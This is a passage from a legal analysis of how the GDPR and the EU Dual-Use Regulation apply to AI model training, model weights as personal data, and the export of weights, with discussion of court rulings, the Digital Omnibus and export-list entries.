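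The Italian authority was the first to use these powers against a large language model. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to keep their conversations out of training. The authority kept investigating, and in November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reports the authority's finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. The authority also ordered a media campaign to inform the public about AI training.

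The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction alone and never examined the alleged infringements. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) took the ruling to overturn the substance of the decision, but that commentary appeared the day after the judgment, before the court had published its reasons.

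The jurisdiction point rests on the GDPR's "one-stop shop", under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when the Italian investigation began, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. By the time of the fine it had set one up in Ireland, and the court held that Italy could no longer take the decision. The judgment therefore gives no guidance on whether a developer may train on personal data in this way. The annulled fine had been the only final GDPR enforcement action against generative AI in Europe, by the Cross-Border Data Forum's count.

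The Paris developer could not use the same defence, because the French authority, the CNIL, would lead from the start. The difference in speed between the Italian authority's two actions is more relevant to the developer. The authority stopped the processing in ten days but took about nineteen months to impose a fine. The fine remained legally in place for sixteen months but was in effect for only four.

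In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority went to the Irish High Court over the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok, the AI model offered on the platform. X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May and August, and made the commitment permanent in September. The dispute led the authority to ask the EDPB for its opinion. The case shows that an authority can remove data from a developer's training plans within weeks and without a final decision, although X kept its model and could still train on other data.

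The Higher Regional Court of Cologne came closer to ruling on the merits. On 23 May 2025 it refused a consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia an injunction against Meta's plan to train its models, from 27 May, on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted AI training as a legitimate interest and found no equally effective method that would intrude less, because large amounts of data are necessary and Meta could not fully anonymise them with reasonable effort. In the balancing test, it gave weight to the fact that the posts were already public, that Meta had notified users and let them object, and that Meta removed direct identifiers such as names and email addresses.

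On sensitive data, the court reasoned that users who set their posts to public had made their own data manifestly public. For other people mentioned in the posts, it held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal. The court took this approach from an earlier Court of Justice judgment about search engines, but the approach is hard to reconcile with *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. The ruling is also provisional. It was made in summary proceedings, in which the court could examine the facts only briefly and no further appeal was possible.

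Even taken at face value, the Cologne ruling helps Meta more than it helps the Paris developer. Meta trained on its own users' posts and could notify them in its apps. A developer that scrapes strangers' websites can't notify people this way, so it can't rely on the facts that mattered most to the Cologne court.

### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers may soon change the GDPR's rules on AI training. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. A new Article 88c of the GDPR would have named legitimate interest as a legal ground for processing personal data to develop and operate AI. An exception in Article 9 would have covered sensitive data incidentally included in training sets.

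The Council, where the Member States' governments negotiate, has gone back and forth on Article 88c. An earlier working text kept it, according to ztfr.eu, but the April compromise text explicitly rejected it, as Agence Europe (2026) reported. The EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor had supported the idea in February, provided lawmakers added safeguards. The Irish presidency of the Council then revived the provision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments had agreed on a negotiating position on 21 October, which includes the provision as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations between the institutions can start only after that, so the present law still governs any training run under way now.

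According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Council's text would let developers process personal data on the ground of legitimate interest when developing or operating an AI system or model. The balancing test would remain, because it is part of Article 6(1)(f). Safeguards and the right to object would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal ground. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only as an incidental residue. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

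Supporters want legal certainty. In September, business associations complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that an earlier draft recognised legitimate interest only in a recital, which could lead national authorities to interpret it in different ways. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) also argues for both legitimate interest as a legal basis and the exception for sensitive data.

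The harshest criticism is in noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the Vienna privacy organisation that Max Schrems chairs. It argues that processing "in the context of AI" would automatically become lawful, including for people who never dealt with an AI company and for posts they wrote decades ago. It also argues that the promised safeguards would add nothing, since the articles they cite already apply. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, makes the milder complaint that the rule could create a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse. The Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026) records a different objection from Latvia, that special rules for one technology undermine a law meant to apply equally to all technologies.

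noyb overstates the first point if Cornelißen is right that the balancing test survives, and the reference to Article 6(1)(f) suggests that he is. It is largely right about the safeguards, because people can already object to training that relies on legitimate interest. EDRi's worry about a presumption is the one that would matter in court. A judge who starts from a statute that names AI development as a legitimate interest has less reason to find the balance against the developer.

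The practical change for ordinary personal data would be modest. Developers already rely on legitimate interest, the EDPB accepts that they can, and ztfr.eu concludes that the Commission's version would have clarified the law without transforming it. The exception for sensitive data would change far more, because it would remove the literal reading of the 2023 judgment, a reading that now puts every web-scale training set in legal doubt.

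Another provision, a new Article 25a, would change when the GDPR applies. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind the codes. The Court of Justice moved in this direction in 2025. A developer that bought such a dataset and could not trace anyone in it could train on it without the GDPR applying.

### Lawful training of a dangerous model

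The GDPR protects people whose data a company processes. If the Paris developer has a legal ground, filters its data, informs the public and completes its impact assessment, the GDPR permits the run whatever the finished model can do, even if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software. The GDPR would not apply to a run that used only computer code, mathematics and synthetic text, with every trace of real people removed.

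A serious reply is that Article 35 refers to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", a wider group than the people in the data, and those rights include life and physical safety. The EDPB gives this reading some support. It lists malicious use that threatens people's safety among the risks of deploying AI models, and says authorities may consider whether a developer has taken steps against misuse such as deepfakes, phishing and manipulative agents. On this view, a developer that trains a model with dangerous cyber skills must assess the danger to everyone, and must consult the authority if it cannot reduce the risk.

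Article 35 supports only part of this argument. Its broad reference to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons" determines whether a controller needs an assessment. The assessment itself, under Article 35(7), must cover risks to the rights and freedoms of "data subjects", the people whose data the controller processes. Recital 75 describes the relevant risks as ones that could result from processing personal data. The argument works well for a model that could impersonate the people whose messages it learned from, because their data create the danger, but badly for a model that can break into servers, since that skill comes mostly from code and practice on hacking tasks. The European Data Protection Board's examples of misuse concern the deployment phase and appear in its discussion of the balancing test, so they do not show that Article 35 requires a developer to assess every danger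 of an unreleased model.

An authority could still take the broader view and treat the entire training run as one processing operation with one set of risks. It would then need staff who can judge whether a model is dangerous, and a remedy that addresses the danger. But its powers cover the processing of personal data, so the developer could comply by removing personal data from its training set and retraining, and the new model would be about as good at breaking into servers as the old one.

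## Whether model weights contain personal data

The GDPR covers a training run on text about people. If the developer then deletes that text and keeps only the weights, the GDPR covers the weights only if they are themselves personal data. In that case, storing them is processing, and sending a copy abroad may be a restricted transfer. Otherwise, the GDPR applies only to what people type into the model and what it produces about people.

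### Identifiability and the SRB judgment

Under recital 26 of the GDPR, whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about website visitors' IP addresses, the Court of Justice held that a means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or it requires disproportionate effort. Information that does not relate to an identifiable person is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

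In *EDPS v SRB* (4 September 2025), the Court decided that the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that handles failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without telling the commenters that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them.

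The CJEU's press release on the case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), reports three findings. First, coded data are not personal data in every case and for every person, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. Second, the SRB's duty to inform nevertheless depended on whether the SRB itself could identify people when it collected the comments, not on whether Deloitte could. Third, an opinion relates to the person who expressed it, without any need to examine its content, purpose or effects. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Data Protection Report (2025) notes that the Court called that regulation's definition of personal data essentially identical to the GDPR's.

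The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) follow this relative approach, under which anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with them (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The Commission wanted to rewrite the GDPR's definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, but the Council would keep the existing one, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

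### Hamburg's argument that a model stores no personal data

The data protection authority of Hamburg, the HmbBfDI, took the clearest position against treating weights as personal data. The HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues in four steps:

1. Before training, software splits text into tokens, fragments usually shorter than a word. "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model does not store the name.
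2. The model keeps only numbers that represent how tokens relate to each other across all the training text. That "ller" often follows "Mü" is a fact about German, not about a woman called Müller.
3. In the Court's earlier cases, personal data were things such as internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which all serve to point to a particular person or their property. Tokens and the relations between them do not.
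4. The weights therefore relate to nobody, and it does not matter what means of identification anyone has.

The HmbBfDI adds a fallback argument for cases where researchers have made a model repeat its training data. A match between the output and the training data may be a coincidence. A deliberate attack takes expertise, and the attacker needs the original training data to confirm that it worked. That effort may be disproportionate under *Breyer*, and bypassing a developer's safeguards may be a crime in Germany.

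The authority therefore concludes that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, that people have no right to access or erase anything in the model itself, and that unlawful training does not make later use of the model unlawful.

The argument from tokens would imply that ordinary text files contain no personal data either, because computers store all text as numbers. The authority distinguishes models from encrypted files on the ground that a key restores an encrypted file in full, whereas nothing restores a model's whole training set. But the GDPR does not require full restoration, and a private telephone number is personal data even if everything around it is lost. It is also harder to argue that information must serve to identify someone since the Court held that an opinion relates to its author regardless of its purpose.

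The fallback argument is weakest for the developer, which already has the weights, the training data and the experts, and stronger for a small firm that downloads a model and has none of the training data.

The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) may no longer hold this view. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at Erlangen-Nuremberg, reports in *AI hot mess* that the authority's head abandoned it at the Cologne hearing on Meta in May 2025. Her sources are two people who attended, one of them on the plaintiff's side, and the court's minutes do not record what the authority told the judges. Five days later, the authority told users in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that training data become "irrevocably incorporated" into models. That statement fits badly with the 2024 paper but does not retract it.

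### The EDPB's test

Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, whether a model is anonymous depends on what someone could extract from it, regardless of the form in which it stores the information. Information can relate to a person even when only software can read it. Training may leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights, and the model is not anonymous if anyone can obtain that data by means reasonably likely to be used.

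A developer that claims its model is anonymous must show that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the weights, and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant" for every person in the training data. Authorities judge each model separately, and a developer that cannot document its claim may breach the GDPR for that reason alone.

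An internal model may qualify as anonymous more easily than a public one, since only employees can try to extract data from it. But the assessment must also cover unintended disclosure and third parties who might gain access. The Paris developer could not rely on its staff's good behaviour if outsiders had a realistic chance of stealing the weights.

The law firm VISCHER (2024) proposed a middle position, in which a model holds only the few personal details that it memorised, in coded form, and the prompt is the key. Whether anyone is likely to use that key depends on the application. *EDPS v SRB* differs in an important way, though it might seem to favour this reading. Deloitte did not have the key to the SRB's codes, whereas anyone who receives the weights can type any prompt.

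### How much training text researchers can extract

Attacks on released models show that extracting training data is practical. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to output training text by asking it to repeat one word forever, using about $200 in queries. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal details. The HmbBfDI objected that the $200 figure did not include the researchers' expertise or the work of comparing outputs with nine terabytes of text.

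Later experiments recovered much longer passages. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would reproduce the next 50 exactly. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would do so more than half the time for passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. Even the largest models had memorised little of most books.

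*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) tested commercial models by giving them the opening of a book and repeatedly asking them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced about 77% of the same novel nearly word for word, without any attempt to bypass its safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4% before refusing to continue.

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and notes that repetition makes this more likely. A private person's address appears in training data less often than a famous novel, but frequency is not a reliable guide to which personal details a model retains. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) examined models after further training on specialised documents. In one dataset, details in document headers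 were among the most frequent text, but the models memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. Extraction rates also differed sharply across seven languages, even for models trained on the same data.

A model can reproduce text from its training data without having memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a test in which capable models reproduced training text very often, but reproduced comparable text from outside the training data at essentially the same rate, because they were copying words already in the prompt. Only a comparison of this kind can show that a model memorised something, so the Hamburg data protection authority was right that a match proves little by itself.

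None of this helps the developer of a frontier model much under the EDPB's test, because personal data include facts about public figures. In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection authority, Pesch (2025) points out that chatbot users can extract training data with a prompt as simple as "Who is…". A model that can correctly describe a politician's career from its weights alone holds information about an identified person. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), staff of the federal authority, also concluded in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen* that personal data can be extracted from language models, citing research and the EDPB's opinion.

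The weights of a general-purpose language model are therefore probably personal data, at least for the company that trained it. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

### Storage, erasure and unlawful training

If weights are personal data, the developer needs a legal ground to keep an unreleased model on a disk in Sweden, even if nobody runs it. The limit on storage time for agents' logs also applies to the weights, and the developer must secure the file appropriately. Every backup or copy to another machine is also processing.

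If weights contain personal data, people could ask the developer what the weights contain about them under Article 15 of the GDPR and, in some circumstances, demand erasure under Article 17. The developer can't search the weights for a name as it would a database. It can only question the model and see what comes out. Pesch argues that removing data from a model is usually laborious, not impossible as providers tend to suggest, but that removal may make the remaining data easier to extract. A filter that blocks answers about a person could sometimes be enough, but it wouldn't protect the data in a stolen copy, since the thief could run the weights without the filter.

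Unlawful training also matters more if the weights contain personal data. If the same developer later uses the model, the EDPB expects authorities to count the unlawful training against it in the balancing test for legitimate interest. A company that acquires the model should check how the developer obtained the data, and especially whether a court or authority has already found an infringement. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, its past breach does not affect the lawfulness of later use. On Hamburg's view, this would apply to every language model.

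### Sending weights out of the Union

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer is lawful if the Commission has decided that the destination protects personal data adequately, as it has for Japan. Otherwise the exporter usually needs safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved contract terms. Under the *Schrems II* judgment (2020), the exporter must also check whether the destination's laws, especially on government access to data, would undermine those clauses.

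The EDPB's 2023 guidelines on transfers define one as a disclosure by a controller or processor subject to the GDPR to a *separate* controller or processor in a third country. This leads to different results across the transfer case:

| Variant | If the weights contain personal data | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Copy to the developer's own foreign server | Chapter V does not apply if the same legal entity holds both copies, though the developer must still keep the data secure. It does apply if a foreign subsidiary or cloud provider receives the copy. | The GDPR does not apply to the copy. |
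| Licence to a foreign firm | This is a restricted transfer, so the developer needs an adequacy decision or safeguards. | The GDPR does not apply to the copy. |
| Theft | The developer has not made a transfer, but it has suffered a personal data breach and may have failed in its security duty. | Losing the weights is not a personal data breach. Losing training data or logs about people would be. |
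| Remote access for a foreign customer | The weights stay in Sweden. Chapter V applies to answers that contain personal data, if the customer is a business or other organisation. | The result is the same, because answers can contain personal data even if the weights do not. |

Hamburg's view has a perverse result for the last of these variants. If a foreign company asks the model in Sweden about a named person, the answer is a restricted transfer. If the developer instead licenses the whole model to that company, Chapter V does not apply, even though the company generates the same answer on its own computers. The developer also has less control over the licensed model, because it can cut off remote access but cannot recall a copy.

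Even on the EDPB's view, the rules on transfers, like those on training, do not depend on how dangerous the model is. If the developer licenses a model that can attack hospital software, the standard clauses require the parties to describe the data, the purpose of the transfer and the security measures, and to assess the destination's laws, but not to describe what the model can do. The licensee also agrees to limit onward transfers, which would incidentally restrict further copying of the weights. Erasing data on request would be the licensee's hardest promise to keep, for the same reason that it is hard for the developer.

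Chapter V of the GDPR can still block a transfer. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers to the United States, and fined TikTok €530 million, mainly over transfers to China. A developer that wanted to license its weights to a Chinese firm might be unable to show that the personal data in them would be safe from the Chinese state. But it could send the same model, even a dangerous one, to a firm in Japan under the EU's adequacy decision, without signing standard contractual clauses. A small hospital chatbot that had memorised patients' records would face the same rules, and probably closer scrutiny, because health data are sensitive.

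## Whether model weights are a controlled item on the EU export list

Export controls depend on what an item can do, unlike the GDPR's transfer rules. The Dual-Use Regulation (Regulation 2021/821) covers items with both civilian and military uses. It requires a licence to export anything listed in its Annex I from the Union, and sending a file electronically counts as an export.

Annex I has no entry for AI models, but weights can still be a listed item if they meet the description in an entry written for something else.

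### How the list works

The version of the list in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) has ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9). Each category has five groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Entry 4D004, for example, is software (D) in the category for computers (4).

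Most entries on the EU list copy decisions made by four groups of states. Most entries on computers and electronics come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which deals with conventional arms and dual-use technology. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, and the other two cover missiles and nuclear supplies. The groups decide by consensus, and Russia, a Wassenaar member, has blocked additions.

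The Commission amends Annex I by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within two months. Changes must conform to international commitments, according to the explanatory memorandum reproduced by KPMG (2025). Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* reports that in a January 2024 White Paper, the Commission looked for a way to add items that a few states had blocked and others supported. In May 2025 the Member States told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* confirms that the November 2025 update included items on which the multilateral export control groups had not reached unanimity. These items have numbers in the 500s, such as 3A501.

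### Software or technology

Annex I defines software as a collection of one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". A program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, or that can be converted into such a form. Weights are numbers that a separate program, often a public one, reads and uses in its calculations. On a literal reading, a file of weights alone is therefore not software. The opposing argument is that a court should treat the weights and the program as one, because the same program can run a translator or a hacking tool depending on which weights it loads. A developer that exports both together is exporting software on either view.

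Technology means "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of goods, and can take the form of technical data or technical assistance. Examples of technical data include diagrams, formulae and "models", and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* records that the 2025 update added "algorithms". "Models" almost certainly refers to engineering models, but the examples are open-ended and weights are plainly information. However, technology controls attach to particular items, so the weights must be information for making or using something on the control list.

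Kolja Brockmann discussed both classifications in a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Brockmann found that how the rules apply to AI models is open to interpretation and that many governments are unclear about it themselves. The choice matters because different tests and exemptions follow from it:

| | If weights are software | If weights are technology |
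|---|---|---|
| Usual test | They are "specially designed or modified" for a listed purpose. | They are "required" for a listed item. |
| Already in the public domain | Exempt | Exempt |
| Basic scientific research | No exemption | Exempt |
| Ordinary retail sale | Exempt, with an exception for information security | No exemption |
| Reporting security flaws | No exemption from the intrusion-software entry | Exempt from the matching technology entry |

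Annex I does not define "specially designed". Some national authorities interpret it more strictly than others, according to SIPRI, so French and Swedish officials could classify the same model differently. Annex I defines "required" technology as only the portion that is "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions.

Brockmann suggests looking for evidence of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic learning algorithms have so many uses that they will rarely be "required" for anything. Training data selected and labelled for a task reveal more about the intended use, and the finished model reveals still more. The method works best for arms producers, which often build their own datasets, and worst for general-purpose models.

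### Published weights and scientific research

Under Annex I, software or technology is in the public domain if it has been made available without restrictions on its further dissemination, other than copyright restrictions. Weights that anyone may download and pass on therefore need no export licence, even if they match an entry. Some "open" models come with conditions, such as Meta's Llama licences, which prohibit certain uses and require very large companies to ask for permission. These models probably still qualify as public domain, because conditions on use are not clearly restrictions on dissemination. Weights released only to approved applicants who agree not to share them do not qualify.

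The exemption does not clearly cover the first publication. The weights are private until they are uploaded, so a developer that publicly releases a listed model is arguably exporting a listed item. Once the weights are online, anyone can copy them, so a licence requirement would achieve nothing.

The exemption for basic scientific research covers work done principally to acquire new knowledge of fundamental principles, and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. A company training a commercial model will rarely meet that definition. A university laboratory might, but the exemption would apply to weights only if they count as technology.

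A Dutch dispute over a scientific paper tested both exemptions. In 2012 the government of the Netherlands required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the American journal *Science* a paper on how H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible through the air between ferrets. Fouchier's employer obtained the licence but challenged the requirement. In 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government, holding that the research had a practical aim and that the paper went beyond what was already public. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 without settling either point, so it carries little legal authority. Still, the government had treated publication as an export, and the same reasoning would apply to model weights.

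### A general-purpose assistant

A general-purpose assistant meets neither test. It is not specially designed for any listed purpose, because its developer designed it for writing, coding, research and many other uses. No one can identify a portion of its weights that is peculiarly responsible for a listed function, because training spreads each skill across weights that also support many other skills.

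Under Annex I, technology "required" for a listed item remains controlled even when it also applies to uncontrolled goods, so harmless uses do not exempt it. But an authority would first have to show that the technology is "required", and a general model's contribution to any one listed item is hard to single out.

Whether an assistant's weights are listed does not depend on how dangerous the assistant is. A general model capable of the Hugging Face break-in would be unlisted if its hacking skill came from broad training in coding and reasoning. Removing its safeguards would probably not change this, because a version that complies with every request is still a general model.

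Reinforcement learning makes the answer less certain when a developer trains the model on thousands of hacking tasks alongside mathematics and programming. If "specially" applies to "modified" as well as to "designed", the mixed purpose probably keeps the model off the list. If any modification for a listed purpose is enough, the hacking tasks might put it on the list. Annex I does not resolve this ambiguity, which could matter for most frontier models.

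### A model tuned to write intrusion software

The case for control is much stronger when a developer fine-tunes a general model to write intrusion software. Annex I defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat protective measures, such as sandboxes, which isolate running code. The software must also extract data, alter data, or change how a program runs so that it executes instructions from outside.

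The list does not control intrusion software as such. It controls the means of producing and using it:

- **4A005:** systems and equipment specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.
- **4D004:** software specially designed or modified for the same purposes.
- **4E001.c:** technology for the development of intrusion software.

If a developer exports the tuned model with the program that runs it, the export matches the wording of 4D004 almost exactly, because the developer modified the model for the generation of intrusion software. This holds even if the original model was harmless and the extra training was cheap.

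A developer that sends only the weights can argue that they are not software. Even then, the weights could be controlled as technology under entry 4E001.c, which may be easier to satisfy than most technology entries. The neighbouring entries 4E001.a and 4E001.b expressly apply the General Technology Note, which contains the "required" test, but 4E001.c does not mention the Note. The weights would still have to be "specific information necessary for" developing intrusion software. The developer could object that people write such software without the model, but so strict a reading of "necessary" would also exempt almost every manual and blueprint, since people can usually manage without any particular one.

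A security firm may tune a model to find software flaws and write exploits that prove the flaws are real, so that the software's makers can fix them. Some of those exploits will meet the definition of intrusion software even though their purpose is defensive. Annex I exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology controls in 4E001.a and 4E001.c, but not from the software control in 4D004. The firm would therefore want the authority to classify its weights as technology. Even then, the exemption covers the process of reporting or analysing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it, not the sale of the model to a foreign customer.

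### A model tuned on pathogen design

The biological entries mostly cover physical items. Category 1 lists specific viruses, bacteria and toxins, and certain genetic material from them. Category 2 lists equipment such as fermenters. The 2025 update added some peptide synthesisers, which are machines that assemble short chains of amino acids.

The most relevant control is entry 1E001, which covers technology for developing or producing the listed materials. "Development" includes design and design research. If a company trained a model on the genomes of listed viruses, and the model then proposed mutations that would help one of them spread or escape immunity, the model's weights would arguably be technical data for the development of a listed virus. The weights could also plausibly count as "peculiarly responsible" for the result if other methods could not produce those designs.

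This argument has more weak points than the one on intrusion software. Category 1 has no matching software entry for pathogens, so it would not cover weights if they count only as software. Category 2 lists software for certain DNA synthesisers that can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequences, but a model that only outputs a sequence for someone else to build does not fit that entry. The "required" test is also hard to apply, because the pathogen entries only list names and set no performance level that a technology could help to achieve.

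The most serious gap concerns new organisms. If the model designs a virus that is not on the list and contains no listed genetic material, the weights are not technology for a listed item, however dangerous the virus is. A biology model for designing vaccines and enzymes would normally be unlisted for the same reason as the general assistant, even if it could design pathogens.

### Chips on the list, weights off it

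The 2025 update did add an entry for AI processors. Entry 3A501.a.16 covers chips with a "total processing performance" of 6,000 or more. This figure is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that performs 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 6,000. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip from 2022, scores nearly 16,000. Entry 4A507 covers computers that contain such chips.

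These entries do not cover the weights that run on the hardware. Entry 4E001.a controls technology for the "use" of listed computers, including their operation, but only if it is "required". Weights do not meet that condition because they do not give the computer its speed. Category 4 does mention "weights" in its definition of "neural computers", but these are specialised machines whose hardware can itself modify the connections between components. The definition does not describe files that an ordinary AI chip reads from memory.

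The latest update to the list, Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, took effect on 20 November 2026. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) describes additions in chipmaking equipment, integrated circuits, information-security libraries and aerospace. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) adds that the new chip controls cover some advanced computing circuits and assemblies. Neither mentions an entry for AI models or weights, or a training-compute threshold like the AI Act's.

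### The American entry on weights

The United States did create an export-control entry for model weights, 4E091. It was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The entry classified weights as technology and covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. It did not cover published weights, or closed models less powerful than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The rule also covered some weights that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips, though it exempted many transfers by companies based in the United States and eighteen allies, including France and Sweden.

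Most of the framework's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it, arguing that the rules would burden companies and damage relations with countries in the lower tiers. The Bureau promised a replacement, but its first measures concerned chips. Guidance issued on 13 May warned that exporting advanced chips, or giving access to them, could require a licence if the recipient would train models for weapons or military-intelligence purposes in countries such as China. In January 2026, the Bureau changed its licensing policy for some chip exports to China. The Bureau never enforced 4E091, so the entry is an example of how to draft a control but provides almost no evidence of how well one would work.

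### Whether the EU should add an entry

Supporters of an EU list entry for model weights can argue that the 2025 update created an inconsistency. A French company needs a licence to send one H100 to Brazil, but unless an end-use control applies, it needs none to send the weights of a general model it trained on ten thousand H100s. The weights may matter more, since the recipient gets a trained model and can copy it without limit. The current tests also depend on purpose, so they cover a modest model tuned for hacking but miss a stronger one that learned to hack through general training.

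The EU could add a general entry for model weights to Annex I and still let developers send them to close partners without individual licences. Annex II contains general authorisations for exporting certain items to certain destinations, as the Council of the EU explains.

The threshold is the main problem. Training compute is a poor guide to the dangers that export control addresses, although it is easy to measure in advance and developers already estimate it for the AI Act. Tuning takes a small fraction of the compute used for the original model, and specialised biology models can be far smaller than general assistants. A limit of 10^26 operations could therefore miss both of the tuned models above while covering a large model that is bad at hacking and biology. A threshold based on tested abilities would track these dangers better, but national licensing offices would need the expertise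 to run or check the tests.

Enforcement would also be hard. Brockmann notes that authorities see little of electronic transfers and may need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Listing model weights would not restrict training or internal use within the EU. Listed items can also move freely between member states, except for the especially sensitive ones in Annex IV. A licence requirement would do little to prevent theft.

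Brockmann argues that controls cannot cover every transfer of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade, so SIPRI's proposals are narrower than 4E091. SIPRI proposes that governments specify which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons, and publish guidance on when a model is "required" technology or "specially designed" software. Governments could also add entries for sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition, with technical parameters that make models easier to classify. They could also extend military end-use controls to more destinations and users.

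The narrower approach has better prospects, partly because adding weights to the list would require all the Member States to accept a commitment that the United States has abandoned. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the 2025 additions brought the EU closer to the United States, which had already adopted many of them, but there is no American control on weights to match. The Commission could issue guidance without such agreement, drafting it alongside its evaluation of the regulation. The guidance could settle whether weights are software or technology, and whether training on a mixture of tasks counts as modifying a model for one of them. That would give the makers of tuned models a clear answer, but it would still leave most general-purpose models off the list, where the need for a licence depends on the recipient and the intended use.

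## Exporting a model that is not on the list

A developer can send an unlisted model out of the Union without a licence unless one of the Dual-Use Regulation's controls on unlisted items applies. Those controls cover any dual-use item, so they could apply to nearly every frontier model. Most of the controls depend on how the recipient plans to use the item and what the exporter knows about those plans.

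### How a file becomes an export

Under Article 2 of the Dual-Use Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2021/821*), a company exports software or technology when it transmits it electronically outside the EU's customs territory or makes it available in electronic form to people or organisations there. Uploading weights to a server in Virginia is a transmission, while keeping them in Sweden and sending an engineer in Singapore a download link makes them available.

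The exporter is whoever decides to transmit the file or make it available. The definition does not mention payment, a contract or a change of ownership, so a developer can export a model to itself. Sending a copy to a foreign branch or subsidiary, or to a rented server abroad, is an export. One of the Union's general licences, EU007, covers technology transfers within a corporate group, which would be unnecessary if those transfers were not exports.

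Some of this remains unsettled. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers 2024, records that national experts were still discussing electronic transfers and the definition of "exporter". It is also unclear whether weights are software or technology, the only things the definition of electronic export covers. If they were neither, sending them over the internet would not be an export. A court would probably avoid that result, because Article 2 defines neither term and the strict definitions are in Annex I, which describes the listed items.

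### Weapons and military uses

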